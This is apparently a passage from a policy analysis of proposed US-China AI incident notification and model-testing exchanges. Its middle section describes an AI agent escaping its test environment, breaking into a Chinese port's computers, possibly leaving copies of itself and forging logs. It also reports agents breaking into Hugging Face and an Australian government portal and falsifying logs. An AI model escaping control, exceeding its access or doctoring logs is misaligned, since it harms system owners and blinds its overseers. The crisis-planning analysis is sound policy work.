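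The third gap is that the AI channel has no published rules for what happens after a warning. The two sides could require, for example, an acknowledgement within an hour and a written explanation within a week. Their militaries already have joint rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and officers from both countries met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit to review how each side had followed them, Global Times reported. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

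Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the channel is easily achievable but doubts that the two sides would use it effectively. He also notes that it excludes the private sector, although companies run most of the systems that could cause an incident.

### If an American agent entered a Chinese port

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into the computers that assign ships to berths in a Chinese port. This scenario is plausible. In July 2026, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and forged logs to try to hide it. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents broke into an Australian government data portal.

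The port would probably notice first, because its staff would see strange logins or ships sent to the wrong berths. They would know that someone had broken in from rented servers in the United States, but not that the intruder was an AI agent or that nobody had ordered the attack. They might report it to CNCERT, which handles ordinary cyber incidents. The company could take much longer to find out, since agents of this kind can operate for months without anyone noticing.

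The kind of message the channel had to carry would depend on whether the company or the port found out first. If the company did, it would have to tell the American government, and it might be slow to do so. Officials in Washington would then have to admit to Beijing that an American system had broken into a Chinese port, and they would be tempted to wait until they were certain. If the port found out first, Beijing would have to ask Washington whether the system was American. A channel designed only for warnings would be poorly suited to such a question, so the rules should cover enquiries too.

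Chinese officials would need to know:

- which computers the agent had entered, and when;
- which accounts, addresses and software tools it had used;
- whether it was still running, and who could stop it;
- whether it had left copies of itself or a way back in;
- whether anyone had told it to attack;
- whom they could call with technical questions.

Whether anyone ordered the attack is the most important question for preventing a crisis and the hardest to answer convincingly. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, finds it unclear how either capital "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The company's logs could help, but the agent might have forged them, and complete logs would show Chinese officials how the model got in. The Americans would be more convincing if they announced when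 they would shut the agent down and the intrusion then stopped, because the port could check that for itself.

The reverse case is harder. A criminal in a third country could download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack an American power company. The Chinese developer would have no logs of the attack and could not switch the model off, and Beijing might first hear of the attack from Washington. The two governments would have to decide whether an incident belongs to the country of the developer, the operator or the servers. The operator's country is the most practical choice, since the operator can stop the agent, but investigators may not know at first who the operator is.

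### Exchanging ways to test models

Much less is public about the second mechanism. In November, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Neither China's eight points from Washington nor Xi's reported remarks on AI in Shenzhen mention this. The exchange is therefore an American expectation that China has not publicly committed to.

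"Best practices" could mean methods, results or access to the models. Methods would be the easiest to share, but the American government has restricted even those. By early September it had not released the criteria for the classified cyber tests under Trump's June executive order. American negotiators could explain how a laboratory gets a model to show its full ability, but not what test score would concern their government.

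Access to models is the most sensitive subject. Any serious safety evaluation requires access to the system, as some Chinese researchers argue, but according to Asia Society, officials in Washington can easily take this argument as pressure to hand over American technology. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

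The two sides would also have to decide which risks to cover and whether a bad result should have any consequence. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most promising for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants such abilities to spread to others. Since the details of those tests are sensitive, the two sides could more safely begin by discussing how to design a test and report the uncertainty in its results, without sharing the test questions.

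### Skill in one office, authority in another

Asia Society argues that mistrust is one obstacle to these talks and that another is the split between expertise and authority, which belong to different institutions within each country. As long as that split remains, it expects an agreement between leaders to produce "a channel, not a process".

Asia Society says CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but CAISI has had little say over its own leadership or publications. The White House removed Collin Burns as its head because he had worked at Anthropic, and the Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who once ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June, officials reportedly ordered CAISI to pause publishing, but its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, so the pause was either short or incomplete.

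Stronger agencies also want a role in CAISI's area of work. The White House cyber office sought to lead on frontier models, but Trump has since replaced his cyber director after a series of technology outages. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency to insist on a major role in deciding how and when companies release frontier models. Chinese officials might also not welcome CAISI as their technical counterpart, because it has published critical reports on DeepSeek and other Chinese models.

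In China, the CAC has power over releases, while some of CnAISDA's members have the testing skill. Asia Society hopes the talks will push Beijing to give a smaller group of those members real authority. It also suggests watching whether Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joins the Chinese team.

The lead negotiators, Bessent and He, have direct access to their presidents but work mainly on finance and trade. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Bessent's staff is small. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, did some of the preparatory work by sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. No published account of the talks appears to name either CAISI or CNCERT as a participant. In September, Reuters named Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, as possible participants.

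Asia Society's main historical evidence is the Geneva channel, whose end it blames primarily on the use of generalist diplomats and security officials. A new administration might have dropped its predecessor's talks regardless of who attended. However, the American safety institute survived the same transition under a new name, which suggests that technical bodies can last longer than diplomatic posts.

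The argument applies much better to the exchange on testing than to the incident channel. Two officials cannot usefully compare evaluations if neither has run one, but an officer who receives a warning needs to know only whom to contact, not how the model works. Sun, the Tsinghua scholar, adds that a notification system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it rests on "shared vulnerabilities". The two governments could therefore open the channel without waiting for the institutions that Asia Society wants, if they gave the people at each end a direct line to technical experts.

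### A bilateral version of the Network?

The incident channel would let the two governments send each other urgent warnings. The Network has no known system for this. Its members compare test methods over months and publish what they learn. Even if China joined the Network, an American official who learned of a runaway AI agent would still need a direct contact in Beijing.

The exchange on testing is closer to the Network's work. It would have the advantage over the Network of including both countries where most of the leading developers are based, and of having the backing of two presidents. But presidential backing also makes it fragile. The AI talks grew out of the trade negotiations, and a quarrel over chips could stop them. The Network has continued through a change of president in Washington and a change of name, partly because so little of its work depends on leaders. It also publishes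 its guidance, while the two governments have so far published almost nothing about their talks.

A bilateral arrangement would also exclude other countries. The agents that broke into Australia's data portal came from an American company, and a communication channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia. Smaller countries would still need the Network, their own agreements with allies, or a shared incident-reporting system under the UN.

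The two governments could make the testing exchange useful without building anything new by having CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory run the same public set of hacking puzzles on the same open-weight model and compare their scores. Members of the Network did this in 2025. Both organizations have experience with such tests, and neither would have to show the other an unreleased model. American officials would have to let CAISI take part, and Chinese officials would have to specify which ministry the laboratory should report to.
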